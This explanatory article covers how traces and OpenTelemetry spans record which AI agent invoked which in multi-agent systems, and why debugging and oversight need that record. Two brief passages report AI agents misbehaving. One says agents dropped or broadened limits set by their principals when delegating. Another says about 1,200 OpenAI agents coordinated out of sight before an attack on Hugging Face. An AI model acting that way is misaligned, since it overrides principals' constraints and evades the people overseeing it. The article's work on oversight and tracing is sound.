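# Tracing and visualising which AI agent invoked which in multi-agent systems

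## What is an agent tree, and what is a trace?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model requests an action, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before requesting the next one. In a multi-agent system, one agent can start others to do parts of its task, and these can start more. The agents in one run form a hierarchy called the agent tree, in which each agent sits below the one that invoked it. A trace is a record from which software can rebuild such a hierarchy. Each of its timed entries has an identifier and usually the identifier of the entry above it. Engineers developed this kind of record for large web services, years before language models could call one another.

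### Agents that start agents

Agents act through tool calls. A host program shows the model a list of tools, such as a web search or a database query, and the model writes a structured request for one of them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the host program then executes the request and how the result can influence the model's next step.

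Starting another agent is usually a tool call too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does it with a tool named Agent. An invocation is the act of starting an agent or calling one with a task. A subagent is an agent that another agent started to do part of its task. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and invokes other agents to do the parts. A subagent that divides its own task among other agents is also an orchestrator.

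An agent and the subagent it invokes exchange little information. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a Claude Code manual page, explains that a subagent normally starts with a fresh context window (the text that a model can take into account at one time). The subagent receives a task message and some standing instructions, but none of the earlier conversation, and it returns only a summary. If it starts subagents of its own, their intermediate output never reaches the main conversation. So no agent, not even the top one, sees the whole run, and a complete record has to come from the software around them.

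In a handoff, one agent passes control to another. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* gives the example of a triage agent that can hand over to a billing agent, which is then responsible for the next reply. In the guide's contrasting example, a research assistant calls a summarizer as a tool but stays in control and writes the final answer itself.

A programmer can fix all of these connections in advance, so that anyone can read the hierarchy in the source code. *ReDel* (Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2024) described this as the usual arrangement at the time, with a human drawing up a static graph of subproblems and defining an agent for each. The ReDel toolkit instead gave a single root agent a tool for spawning more agents and let the model divide the work, so the code doesn't show how many agents a run will contain. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel-planning tasks,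 96.7% of runs with GPT-3.5-turbo contained two agents or fewer, compared with 41.1% of runs with GPT-4o under the same delegation scheme.

More recent systems use a model trained to make these choices. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), every agent can call a function that launches a new copy of the same model on a subtask. The model chooses how many subtasks to create and what each should contain. It can launch them one after another, when a later subtask needs an earlier result, or all at once. After training, the agents delegated up to ten levels deep. In the program, all of this delegation appears as one function that an agent may call any number of times, or never.

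The code does limit how deep the tree can go. Gandhi and colleagues cap the depth of the recursion, and Claude Code doesn't give the Agent tool to subagents at depth five. Within such limits, each run produces its own tree, which an earlier run of the same request doesn't reliably predict. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) points out that agents may follow different sequences of tool calls for the same request, backtrack after failures, and split tasks in ways that the user did not anticipate.

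Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes a middle case, in which a workflow script sets out the plan for many subagents instead of the model deciding turn by turn. A reader can get some idea of the hierarchy from the script before the run, although Claude may have written the script only just before.

### From logs to traces

OpenTelemetry is an open standard, with accompanying software, for recording what programs do. Its *Observability primer* defines observability as the ability to understand a system from outside, by asking questions about it without knowing its inner workings. A program becomes observable through instrumentation, the code that makes it emit records.

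The oldest kind of record is the log, a series of messages with timestamps. Log messages are easy to write and are found in almost all software, but according to OpenTelemetry they usually lack context, such as where a call came from. A span provides that context. It records a single operation, with its name, start and end times, and any other details the programmer attaches. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one request. The top span, called the root span, covers the request from start to finish.

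This vocabulary goes back to a technical report from Google, Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010), in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*. Their main example is a web search. A front-end server may send one query to many hundreds of other servers, each with its own piece of the index, and also to systems that check spelling or look for images, news and advertisements. An engineer who sees only that the search was slow cannot tell which service caused the delay. The engineer may not even know which services took part, because teams add and change them from week to week. (With agents, the list of participants can change from one run to the next.)

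Sigelman and colleagues considered two ways to connect the scattered records. Software can infer the connections statistically from the messages that servers send and receive, which requires no change to the programs but a good deal of data. Or the programs can tag every record. Dapper, Google's system, does the tagging:

- Every span has an identifier.
- Every span except the root also carries the identifier of its parent, the span that gave rise to it.
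- All spans of one request share a trace identifier.

To draw the request, software collects the spans with the same trace identifier, finds the one without a parent, attaches every span that has it as parent, and repeats this for each attached span. The calling program has to pass the identifiers along with each call, or the software can't connect the spans. Dapper was not the first system to work this way, and the Dapper report names two similar systems, Magpie and X-Trace. Dapper differed from them in having been used for two years across nearly all of Google's production software.

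The method applies to agents with little change. The orchestrator's work becomes the root span, and each subagent's work becomes a span below it. However, the entries in a trace are operations, mostly calls to models and tools, whereas an agent tree lists only agents. Software can build an agent tree from a trace by selecting the spans that represent an agent's work, but only if the instrumentation marked those spans.

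### A report with an old sales figure

Suppose that a user asks an agent called the Coordinator for a report on how a product is selling. The Coordinator invokes a Researcher, which invokes two further agents, Search-1 and Search-2, in parallel. Search-2 finds a page from the previous year and returns its sales figure, 4.1 million, as if it were current. The Researcher includes the figure in its summary to the Coordinator, and the Coordinator passes the summary on to a Writer, which it invokes next. The Writer puts the figure in the report and hands off to a Reviewer, and the Reviewer publishes it. A plain log of the run might look like this:

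```
10:00:00  Coordinator  started
10:00:06  Researcher   started
10:00:11  Search-1     started
10:00:11  Search-2     started
10:00:19  Search-2     finished, result: "sales 4.1 million"
10:00:24  Search-1     finished, result: "prices of three rivals"
10:00:33  Researcher   finished, result: summary
10:00:38  Writer       started
10:01:20  Reviewer     started
10:01:21  Writer       finished
10:01:52  Reviewer     called tool: publish
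10:01:54  Reviewer     finished
10:01:55  Coordinator  finished
```

Every line is correct, and yet the log leaves open who started whom. The Coordinator might have started both searches itself, or Search-1 might have started Search-2. Galliart (2026), in *How to Trace Multi-Agent AI Swarms with Jaeger v2*, describes working from records of this sort. Galliart, a developer, had built a system in which a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a fixer wrote code together, and when something went wrong the timestamps and text dumps did not show which agent was responsible. With parent identifiers, software can draw the same run as a tree:

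```
Coordinator
├── Researcher
│   ├── Search-1
│   └── Search-2    (returned the old figure)
└── Writer
    └── Reviewer    (by handoff; published the report)
```

An agent's invocation path is the chain of invocations from the top of the tree down to that agent. The path for Search-2 is Coordinator, Researcher, Search-2. The Reviewer is a child of the Writer because the Writer invoked it, even though the Writer no longer leads after the handoff and finishes before the Reviewer does. It is not unusual for a child to outlast its parent. Sigelman and colleagues found many services at Google that answered their caller before their own helpers had finished.

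### Invocation, information and authority

The tree contains the invocations and nothing else. Two other relations connect the same agents, and they follow routes of their own.

| Relation | What it connects | In the example |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Invocation | an agent and the agent that called it | Coordinator to Researcher and to Writer; Researcher to Search-1 and to Search-2; Writer to Reviewer |
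| Flow of information | the source of some content and whoever receives it | Search-2 to Researcher to Coordinator to Writer to Reviewer (the sales figure) |
| Authority | a permission and the actions taken under it | from the user, or from someone else, to the Reviewer's act of publishing |

The old figure was passed up two levels of the tree and then down another branch. Neither Search-2 nor the Writer invoked the other, so someone who traced the Reviewer's invocation path back to the top would pass through the Writer and the Coordinator but miss the agent that made the mistake. Such systems normally pass information this way. When a Claude Code user asks for several subagents in sequence, each returns its result to the main agent, which passes the relevant part to the next one.

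A parent can also invoke a child and get no information back. In one of ReDel's modes, a parent starts a child, carries on with its own work, and collects the result later with a separate command. Zhu and colleagues warn that the parent may never collect it, though this happened rarely in their tests. The tree then includes a child whose result never reached its parent.

The Reviewer published the report, but the tree does not show who authorised it to do so. The user may have given the Coordinator permission to publish, which then passed down with the task, or the company may have given the Reviewer standing permission months earlier. The tree looks the same in both cases. Mishra and Sharad define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a user or service to an agent, with a scope that does not depend on any single trace. They therefore model two graphs. The execution graph connects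 events by cause, for instance through the parent identifiers of spans. The authority graph connects each delegation to any further delegations derived from it. A separate relation assigns each event to the delegation under which it took place, but standard records do not contain that relation.

Surapani and colleagues instead distinguish between a graph of who passed authority to whom and a graph of where content came from and where it can flow. They argue that a tool call has to bring the two together. The authority graph determines what the agent may do, and the information graph determines whether the content that prompted the call should be allowed to prompt it. In the example, the Reviewer may well have had permission to publish, but that has no bearing on whether the sales figure was right.

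Sources use "delegation" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Zhu and colleagues call their diagram of parents and children a "delegation graph", and Anthropic's manual describes Claude as "delegating" to subagents. In both cases the word means invocation. Mishra and Sharad use it to mean a grant of authority, and an agent can invoke another without granting it any new authority.

Existing records cover the three relations unevenly. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) reviewed 90 studies of agent records and found that logging systems extensively capture agents' local activity, including model calls and tool calls. They capture interactions between agents less consistently, and fewer record the permissions behind an action.

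### When a tree is not enough

The invocations of a run form a tree if there is one agent at the top, every other agent has exactly one invoker, and no chain of invocations leads back to its own start. The invocations in the Coordinator's run form a tree, but the flow of information does not, because the Researcher's summary draws on both searches and so has two arrows leading into it. Such joins are common when agents work in parallel and their results have to be combined.

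Shared agents break the rule that each agent has only one invoker. In Claude Code, the main agent can start subagent A, and A can start subagent B in the background. The main agent can later resume B directly, with B's earlier conversation intact. B has then taken work from two agents, but it can appear in only one place in the tree. Claude Code still counts B at depth two, where it first started. This convention is sensible, but readers of the tree have to know about it.

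Loops are easier to represent. In Galliart's system, the agents evaluate one another's work and go back a step when a quality check fails, much as the Reviewer might return a draft to the Writer. OpenTelemetry describes a trace as a directed acyclic graph of spans, so following its arrows never leads back to the same span. A trace can still record a loop between agents because each span represents one operation, and the Writer's second attempt is a new operation with its own span. However, the same agent then appears in several places, and a reader may mistake it for several agents.

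Messages between peers fit a tree worst. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature in which a lead agent starts several teammates that write to each other directly. They share a list of tasks, and a teammate that finishes one can claim the next free one without waiting for the lead to assign it. The user can also write to any teammate directly. If the Researcher and the Writer were such teammates, one could send the old sales figure straight to the other, and the tree would still show only a Coordinator with two agents under it.

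## Why do debugging and oversight need to know which agent invoked which?

Developers record the agent tree to find where an error entered a run, see whose instructions an agent was following, stop one branch without stopping the rest, work out what each part cost, and hold someone accountable for what an agent did. The tree is far more useful for some of these purposes than for others, and it doesn't show the flow of information or the authority behind an action.

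### An error that no span reported

Sentry sells tracing tools, so it has a reason to make tracing look necessary. Its *Debugging multi-agent AI* is still a useful debugging case because it gives an engineer's account of the search for the error in some detail.

The engineer had built a system of three agents to analyse contested technical questions, such as whether to rewrite a company's Python software in Rust. The Advocate argues for the change and the Skeptic argues against it. The Synthesizer then reads both briefs and writes a balanced analysis.

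The system did well in testing. Later the engineer noticed that the analyses leaned heavily to one side. They weren't plainly wrong, and every span had the status "ok". The engineer opened the trace and read the tool results step by step. The Advocate's web searches were returning three or four solid pieces of evidence per query. The Skeptic had used search terms that matched the data less well, and was getting a single generic result. So the Skeptic wrote a thin brief, and the Synthesizer gave more weight to the brief with the better sources. It had no way to tell that the searches had been unequal, since it saw only the finished briefs. (One detail doesn't fit. The engineer complains of analyses that argued against changes they should have favoured, whereas a weak Skeptic ought to have tilted them the other way.)

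The tree helped with only part of this work. The Advocate and the Skeptic both call a tool named web_search and run at the same time, so a plain log might not show which agent made which search. Parent identifiers link each call to its agent. But the Skeptic did not invoke the Synthesizer, and Sentry's diagram shows the three agents side by side with no link between them. The engineer knew from the design of the system that the Skeptic's brief went to the Synthesizer. The fault was in the text of a search result, which a record of invocations alone would not include.

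*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure among agents that worked in a fixed sequence. The later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. Such checks seem to be rare even with recent models. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues studied more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in which each agent worked for a different person or organisation. They found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim.

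Agents sometimes repair each other's errors in other ways. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) examined 1,828 runs, mostly with older models, for local errors that did not decide the outcome alone. An orchestrator redirected the work after 9.8% of these errors, and a later agent repaired 1.4%. Agents corrected or worked around their own errors much more often, in about 35% of cases. An error that has passed to another agent is therefore likely to stay in the run, and someone may have to trace it back afterwards.

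Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the same need at a company that runs agents for the public. In its Research feature, a lead agent starts subagents that search in parallel. Users complained that the agents were "not finding obvious information", and the developers couldn't see whether the agents had written bad queries, chosen poor sources or run into tool failures. Repeating a request didn't reliably reveal the cause, because the agents could act differently on the next run. Full tracing of the live system let the developers diagnose the failures.

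Anthropic also monitors how agents decide and interact, without looking at the contents of individual conversations, to protect users' privacy. Early versions of the system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, and an engineer could see that from the shape of the invocation tree alone.

### How many failures lie between agents?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to count failures in multi-agent systems. Its data cover 1,642 runs of seven frameworks (ready-made software for building such systems). Six human experts took part in the annotation, which distinguishes 14 kinds of failure in three categories. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and older models, all far less capable than the models of late 2026.

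| Category | Share of failure labels | Examples |
| :-- | --: | :-- |
| System design | 44.2% | an agent repeats steps, or doesn't recognise when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.35% | an agent fails to ask for clarification, or drifts off the task |
| Verification of the task | 23.5% | an agent ends the work too early, or checks the result badly |

The figures are shares of labels, and one run can have several labels, so they don't show that a third of failures happen between agents. The middle category also includes two kinds of failure that can occur inside a single agent, which are drifting off the task and acting in a way that doesn't match its own reasoning. Without these two, the category falls to 11.75% of the labels.

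A later study, *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026), applied the same categories to 310 runs of a single agent that investigated computer outages. The mismatch between reasoning and action, which belongs to the "between agents" category, still appeared in 92% of the failed runs with the model Kimi-K2. A label from that category therefore does not prove that anything went wrong between agents.

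Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, provide better evidence that contact between agents does harm. They examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds, and found that many failures emerged only after the agents had first seen each other's answers. Some agents agreed too early, and some gave up a correct minority answer. Because they selected only failed runs, their count doesn't show how often discussion makes an answer worse overall. An invocation tree would not help much with such failures, because agents that debate as equals usually sit under the same parent whether they correct or mislead each other.

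### Instructions, branches and costs

The case for recording invocations is stronger when someone needs to know whose instructions an agent was following, because a subagent's task message normally comes from the agent that invoked it. Anthropic's lead agent at first gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Each had interpreted its instruction reasonably. The fault was in the lead agent's instructions, so Anthropic had it give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear boundaries.

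Instructions can also change as agents pass them on. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that when agents delegated part of a task, they frequently altered the limits set by their principal (the person or organisation that an agent works for). They dropped, narrowed or broadened limits such as a price ceiling or a requirement to get approval. To find where a limit disappeared, an investigator can read the task messages along the invocation path, starting from the user's request. This works only if the software kept the messages. Sentry's *When agents orchestrate agents, who's watching?* explains that the company's tools record prompts and responses by default, but advises customers with sensitive data to switch this off, which leaves them with a record of which agent invoked which but not of the instructions passed between them.

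The tree is hardest to replace when a user wants to stop one branch. Suppose the Researcher in the sales example has started searches that never end, while another branch is drawing useful charts. The user wants to stop the Researcher and both search agents but keep the charts. If the software stops only the Researcher, the searches may continue with no agent waiting for their results. The software needs a list of everything below the Researcher while the run is still going, so a tree drawn afterwards doesn't help. Anthropic's early agents did search endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Its lead agent also waited for each group of subagents to finish, so one slow search could hold up the whole system. The tree doesn't show whether the Researcher's results have already reached another branch.

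Calculating costs requires the tree less often. Anthropic reported in 2025 that agents used about four times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as chat conversations, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Operators can calculate the cost of a run if every record includes the run's identifier, and the cost of each type of agent if every record includes the agent's name. The tree is needed when the same type of agent works for several others. If the Reviewer also started a search agent to check the figures, a total for all search agents would combine the cost of research with the cost of review. Parent identifiers separate the two. They also help show which agent caused a delay. In an example from Sentry, an orchestrator takes 4.2 seconds but spends 3.8 of them waiting for a subagent that retrieves documents.

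### Answering for an action

When an agent publishes a report or sends a payment, someone may later have to answer for it. The tree of invocations leads from the action back to the first agent of the run, and usually to the person who started the run, but that person may not have authorised the action. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe final records that had lost their history, so nobody could connect an action with the instruction that authorised it. They also warn against judging the agents by the result of the whole run, because the agent that completes the task gets the credit and the score doesn't show what the others did wrong.

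An invocation tree can also leave out important agents. According to Shivam (2026), roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to operate independently found a way to coordinate before the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and records of which agent invoked which would not have been enough to reveal this.

### From five agents to ten thousand

Knowing which agent invoked which matters more as the number of agents grows. In June 2025, Anthropic's lead agent typically started three to five subagents at once, few enough for a patient engineer to read everything they did. By 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* described scripts that run tens to hundreds of subagents in a single session. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, a page about its Kimi models, gives a maximum of 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls per task.

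OpenAI has gone much further. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 OpenAI agents showed in September 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. By OpenAI's account, nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations.

These are maximum figures and record attempts, and ordinary teams may well stay smaller. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, in which most of the gain came from increasing the team from one agent to ten. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty within two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said he had no evidence that the Navier–Stokes problem needed 10,000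 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well. But even ten agents can produce a log that is tedious to sort by hand, especially if they decide for themselves how to divide the work.

### When a log or a test is enough

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to use one agent. Sentry's engineer admits that an earlier project, in which a market analyst handed over to a technical adviser and then to a critic, was really one agent with different tools. A single agent produced the same output faster and more cheaply. *ToMAS* (2026) cites several studies in which simpler systems matched or beat multi-agent ones on an equal budget. That may be changing, as Understanding AI reports a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams outscored single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources.

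In IBM's *When one AI model isn't enough*, the computer scientist Niranjan Balasubramanian argues that dividing work into separate roles allows effective debugging, because each part does one thing and an engineer can examine it alone. This is a fair point about systems with stable roles, but it assumes that the engineer can tell which part produced which record.

In a fixed workflow, where each agent runs once in an order the programmer has set, a flat log contains nearly everything a trace would if it records the run, the agent's name and the full result for each tool call. Sentry's own case involved three agents with fixed roles, and a good log of their searches would probably have led the engineer to the same weak result. A flat log is not enough when several copies of an agent run at once, or when a model decides during the run which agents to start.

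Testing the result can also make the record unnecessary. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes an experiment in which Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had planner agents divide the job of rebuilding a database program and worker agents write the code. A test suite with millions of database queries and known answers then checked the program, and every configuration of the new system passed in full. OpenAI checked its Navier–Stokes proof with Lean, a language for verifying proofs by computer, so nobody needs to know which agent found which step to accept the result. But Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a dispute over who deserved the credit, which the proof's correctness does not settle.

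So a test is enough if it is reliable, if only the result matters, and if a failed run is easy to repeat. Many tasks don't meet these conditions. A balanced analysis has no single correct answer to test against, and Sentry's engineer noticed the bias only because they knew the subject. A run can also pass despite faults that will matter next time. Huang and colleagues found local errors in 54.3% of successful runs. Many were trivial, but agents carried 51 of the 225 errors forward without repairing them. A test at the end of a run cannot undo what the agents have already done, such as publishing the report.

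## How does a trace record which agent invoked which?

When one agent invokes another, the program that runs them opens a span for the new agent and copies the calling span's identifier into it. This is easy inside a single program but harder when the agents run on different machines or when one agent combines the work of several others.

### Opening and closing spans

In the sales example, the user's request reaches a program that runs the Coordinator. A tracing library in this program creates a trace identifier and opens the root span. The library also records which span is current. This record and the trace identifier make up the trace context.

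When the Coordinator's model outputs a call to the Researcher, the program opens another span. The library copies the current span's identifier into the new span's parent field, copies the trace identifier too, and makes the new span current. Whatever the Researcher does next therefore becomes a child of the Researcher's span. When the Researcher finishes, the program closes the span, and the library adds the end time and makes the earlier span current again. An exporter then sends the closed span to a database. The models never receive the identifiers, so they can't leave one out or copy it wrongly.

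Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, gives working code for tracing a single model call. The function opens a span, makes the call and attaches details of the response, and a final block closes the span even if the call fails. Holloran keeps automatic retries inside the span, because otherwise a failed attempt followed by a success looks like one fast call. Developers face a similar choice with agents. The tree will show one agent if the program restarts a crashed Search-2 inside the same span, and two if it opens a new span for each attempt.

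Search-1 and Search-2 are parallel agents that start at the same moment. If the whole program kept only one record of the current span, Search-2 could end up as a child of Search-1. Tracing libraries avoid this by keeping a separate context for each line of execution.

### Passing the context to another machine

The context is in the memory of one program. If the Researcher ran on another company's server, the program there would have no access to the Coordinator's span and would open its own root span, leaving two unrelated traces. Context propagation prevents this by having the caller send its trace identifier and current span identifier with the task. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API* uses the name SpanContext for the part of a span that must be sent this way.

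Tracing companies used to have their own formats for this, which caused trouble when a request passed between customers of different companies. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the organisation that sets many of the web's technical rules, defines a common format. The caller adds a line named traceparent to its web request:

```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
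```

The line has four fields, written in hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) with hyphens between them.

| Field | Digits | In the example | Content |
| :-- | --: | :-- | :-- |
| version | 2 | 00 | the version of the format |
| trace-id | 32 | 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c | the identifier that all spans of the trace share |
| parent-id | 16 | b7ad6b7169203331 | the identifier of the caller's current span |
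| trace-flags | 2 | 01 | a set of switches, of which only one is in use: whether the caller may have recorded its part |

The name "parent-id" is confusing at first because the sender fills it with the identifier of its own span. That identifier becomes a parent identifier only when the receiver opens a span and copies it into the parent field. If the receiver then calls a third program, it keeps the trace-id and replaces the parent-id with the identifier of its own span. In W3C's example, a request passes through the systems of two imaginary tracing companies, Congo and Rojo, and then back to Congo. The trace-id stays the same throughout, and the parent-id changes at each step.

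The traceparent line never contains the full invocation path. An agent five levels down receives the identifier of one span, but no agent names and no record of the levels above that span. A companion line, tracestate, lets tracing companies add their own data, but it keeps only the latest position for each company. Software needs the stored spans to find the whole path.

W3C requires receivers to ignore the line if either identifier is invalid, for example if it is all zeros. The receiver's spans are then not connected to the caller's, which is one of several ways a trace can lose its context.

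Many agents reach their tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard for connecting models to other software. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, written for the software company TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) explains that OpenTelemetry has draft rules for passing the W3C context across an MCP connection. MCP programs don't necessarily follow these rules.

### The Coordinator's run as a list of spans

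The table below shows the run from the sales example as a database might store it. It uses short numbers as span identifiers because they are easier to follow than real ones, which are random and 16 digits long. The operation names come from OpenTelemetry, where `chat` is a call to a model, `execute_tool` is a call to a tool, and `invoke_agent` is an agent's work on a task. The table leaves out most of the model calls.

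| Span | Parent | Agent | Operation |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 01 | none | Coordinator | `invoke_agent` |
| 02 | 01 | | `chat` (requests the Researcher) |
| 03 | 01 | | `execute_tool` start_agent |
| 04 | 03 | Researcher | `invoke_agent` |
| 05 | 04 | | `chat` (requests two searches) |
| 06 | 04 | | `execute_tool` start_agent |
| 07 | 06 | Search-1 | `invoke_agent` |
| 08 | 04 | | `execute_tool` start_agent |
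| 09 | 08 | Search-2 | `invoke_agent` |
| 10 | 09 | | `execute_tool` web_search |
| 11 | 04 | | `chat` (writes the summary) |
| 12 | 01 | | `execute_tool` start_agent |
| 13 | 12 | Writer | `invoke_agent` |
| 14 | 13 | | `execute_tool` transfer_to_reviewer |
| 15 | 14 | Reviewer | `invoke_agent` |
| 16 | 15 | | `execute_tool` publish |

The model call in which the Coordinator requests the Researcher (02) and the tool call that carries out the request are both children of the Coordinator's span. The model call is not the Researcher's parent, because it ends when the model has written the request, before the program carries it out.

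### Rebuilding the agent tree

Only the six `invoke_agent` spans belong in the agent tree. No agent's span has another agent's span as its direct parent, because there is always a tool call in between. Software has to climb past it:

1. Put all of the spans in an index, so that the software can find any span by its identifier.
2. For each `invoke_agent` span, look up the parent.
3. If the parent is a model or tool span, look up its parent in turn, and continue until the climb reaches an `invoke_agent` span.
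4. Record the agent of that span as the invoker.

The parent of the Reviewer's span, 15, is tool call 14, whose parent is the Writer's span, 13, so the Writer invoked the Reviewer. Search-2's span, 09, traces back through 08 to the Researcher's span, 04, so the Researcher invoked Search-2. The Coordinator's span has no parent, so the Coordinator is at the top.

The climb can also fail because a span is missing. Suppose span 12 never reached the database. The Writer's span still has "12" in its parent field, but the index has no such span, and nothing else connects the Writer to the Coordinator. Software that treats every agent without a known invoker as the top of a tree would show the Writer as the start of a separate run. It is better to mark the Writer's invoker as unknown. Software can easily tell this case from the true start of a run, where the parent field is empty.

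Duplicate spans cause a different error. If the Researcher runs on a remote server, the Coordinator's program may record an `invoke_agent` span for the call and the Researcher's program may record another for the work. The climb would then show one Researcher invoking another. OpenTelemetry's distinction between remote and in-process spans is a safer way to identify these duplicates than matching names. Merging all neighbouring agents with the same name would also remove real calls in recursive systems, where agents invoke copies of themselves. Duplicates can also appear on a single machine. Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warns in the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that add-on tracing libraries sometimes repeat what the agent software already records.

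Even a complete set of spans can point to the wrong invoker. tianpan.co's *Agent Identifiability* (2026) points out that a parent span is not the same as a parent agent. Suppose the company's program runs a Filter agent on every web page before Search-2 reads it. The Filter's span opens while Search-2's span is current and becomes its child, so the climb leads to Search-2 as the invoker. But Search-2's model didn't call the Filter and may have no way to. When a model calls an agent, there should be a tool span between the two agents' spans, so software can check for one. This check works only if the instrumentation records tool calls as separate spans.

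### Subagents, handoffs, background agents and messages

When an agent calls a subagent as a tool, the trace contains an agent span for the caller, a tool span below it, and an agent span for the subagent below that, as with the Coordinator and the Researcher. If the caller waits for the result, the tool span lasts as long as the subagent runs.

A handoff can look almost the same. In a sample trace in Sentry's *AI Agent Observability*, a research agent calls a tool named transfer_to_writer, and the writer agent's span is below the tool span. Spans 13 to 15 in the table have this arrangement. The parent fields don't show that the Writer gave up control to the Reviewer. A reader can learn that from the tool's name, or from seeing that the Writer made no further model calls. Software could also record the same handoff by closing the Writer's span before opening the Reviewer's. The current span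 would then be 12 again, and the Reviewer would appear beside the Writer, as if the Coordinator had invoked both.

A tool that starts a background agent returns at once, so its span closes while the agent's span may stay open for an hour, long after the caller has finished. The parent field still works because it holds only a copied identifier and doesn't require the parent span to be open. However, the program must save the context when it invokes the agent, because if the agent waits in a queue, the span that is current when it starts may belong to another task, or there may be no current span.

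The developer may also give the background agent its own trace, for instance because it runs every night. Its first span then has no parent, so the invocation has to be recorded another way. *Span Links*, a manual page from the tracing software company SigNoz, recommends span links for queues and scheduled jobs like this.

An agent that messages a peer does not invoke it. If the Researcher sends the sales figure straight to the Writer, the program can record the message as a tool call in the Researcher's part of the trace, and the Writer's next model call as a child of the Writer's own span. A link from that model call to the tool call would show that the message led to the model call. But a tracing library that passes context along automatically may treat the message like any other request and make the Writer's new span a child of the Researcher's. If that new span has the operation `invoke_agent`,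 the rebuilt tree will wrongly show that the Researcher invoked the Writer.

### Joins and span links

A span's parent field holds one identifier, which is enough for most invocations but not for a join such as the Researcher's summary (span 11). Its parent is the Researcher's span, which correctly shows who wrote the summary but not where its content came from. Recording Search-1's span as the parent instead would leave out Search-2 and suggest that Search-1 wrote the summary. Storing the summary twice, with a different parent each time, would count its cost twice.

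A span link is a pointer from one span to another that doesn't make them parent and child. One span can have many links, so span 11 could keep span 04 as its parent and also link to spans 07 and 09, the two searches. In an example from Packt, a publisher of programming books, several temperature sensors each send their reading in a separate trace. The program that combines the readings starts another trace and links it to all the sensors' traces. Datadog recommends links for work that a program splits among parallel processes and then merges, which is also what an orchestrator does with its subagents.

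OpenTelemetry once let programs add links to a span only when they opened it, partly because links added later complicate the decision about which traces to keep. eyjohn (2020), in *Please (re)-allow recording links after Span creation time*, objected that this rule did not suit programs that wait for several events and then process them together. An agent that waits for its subagents has the same problem, because its span opens before there are any results to link to. OpenTelemetry now allows programs to add links later, but a Perl library documented on MetaCPAN accepts them only when a span opens. Developers using such a library can put the links on a later span, such as span 11, which opens after both searches have finished.

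Links have no fixed meaning. One developer may use a link to show that a result went into a summary, and another to show that an agent started a job. Developers can attach a note to each link, but *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of standard fields for generative AI, has no field for saying what a link means. Software that rebuilds an agent tree from someone else's trace therefore can't safely assume that every link is an invocation, or that every link is a flow of information.

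### OpenTelemetry's names for what agents do

Two programs can both produce valid traces and still use different names for the same operation. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are lists of agreed names that are meant to prevent this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in the text of April 2026, covers agents, and companion pages cover calls to models and tools. Four operations matter most for the agent tree:

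| Operation | What the span represents |
| :-- | :-- |
| `create_agent` | the creation of an agent, usually on a remote service |
| `invoke_agent` | a call to an agent, on a remote service or in the same program |
| `invoke_workflow` | a coordinated process made up of several agents or other operations |
| `execute_tool` | a call to a tool |

A developer may create an agent on a remote service once and then invoke it many times, so software that rebuilds a run should ignore `create_agent`.

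The "kind" of an `invoke_agent` span is CLIENT if the agent runs on a remote service, such as Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and INTERNAL if it runs in the same program as its caller, as agents built with the frameworks LangChain and CrewAI usually do. Both kinds originally shared one definition, but version 1.41 of the conventions gave each its own, according to Greptime (2026), a database company that has followed the conventions release by release. The same version added `invoke_workflow`.

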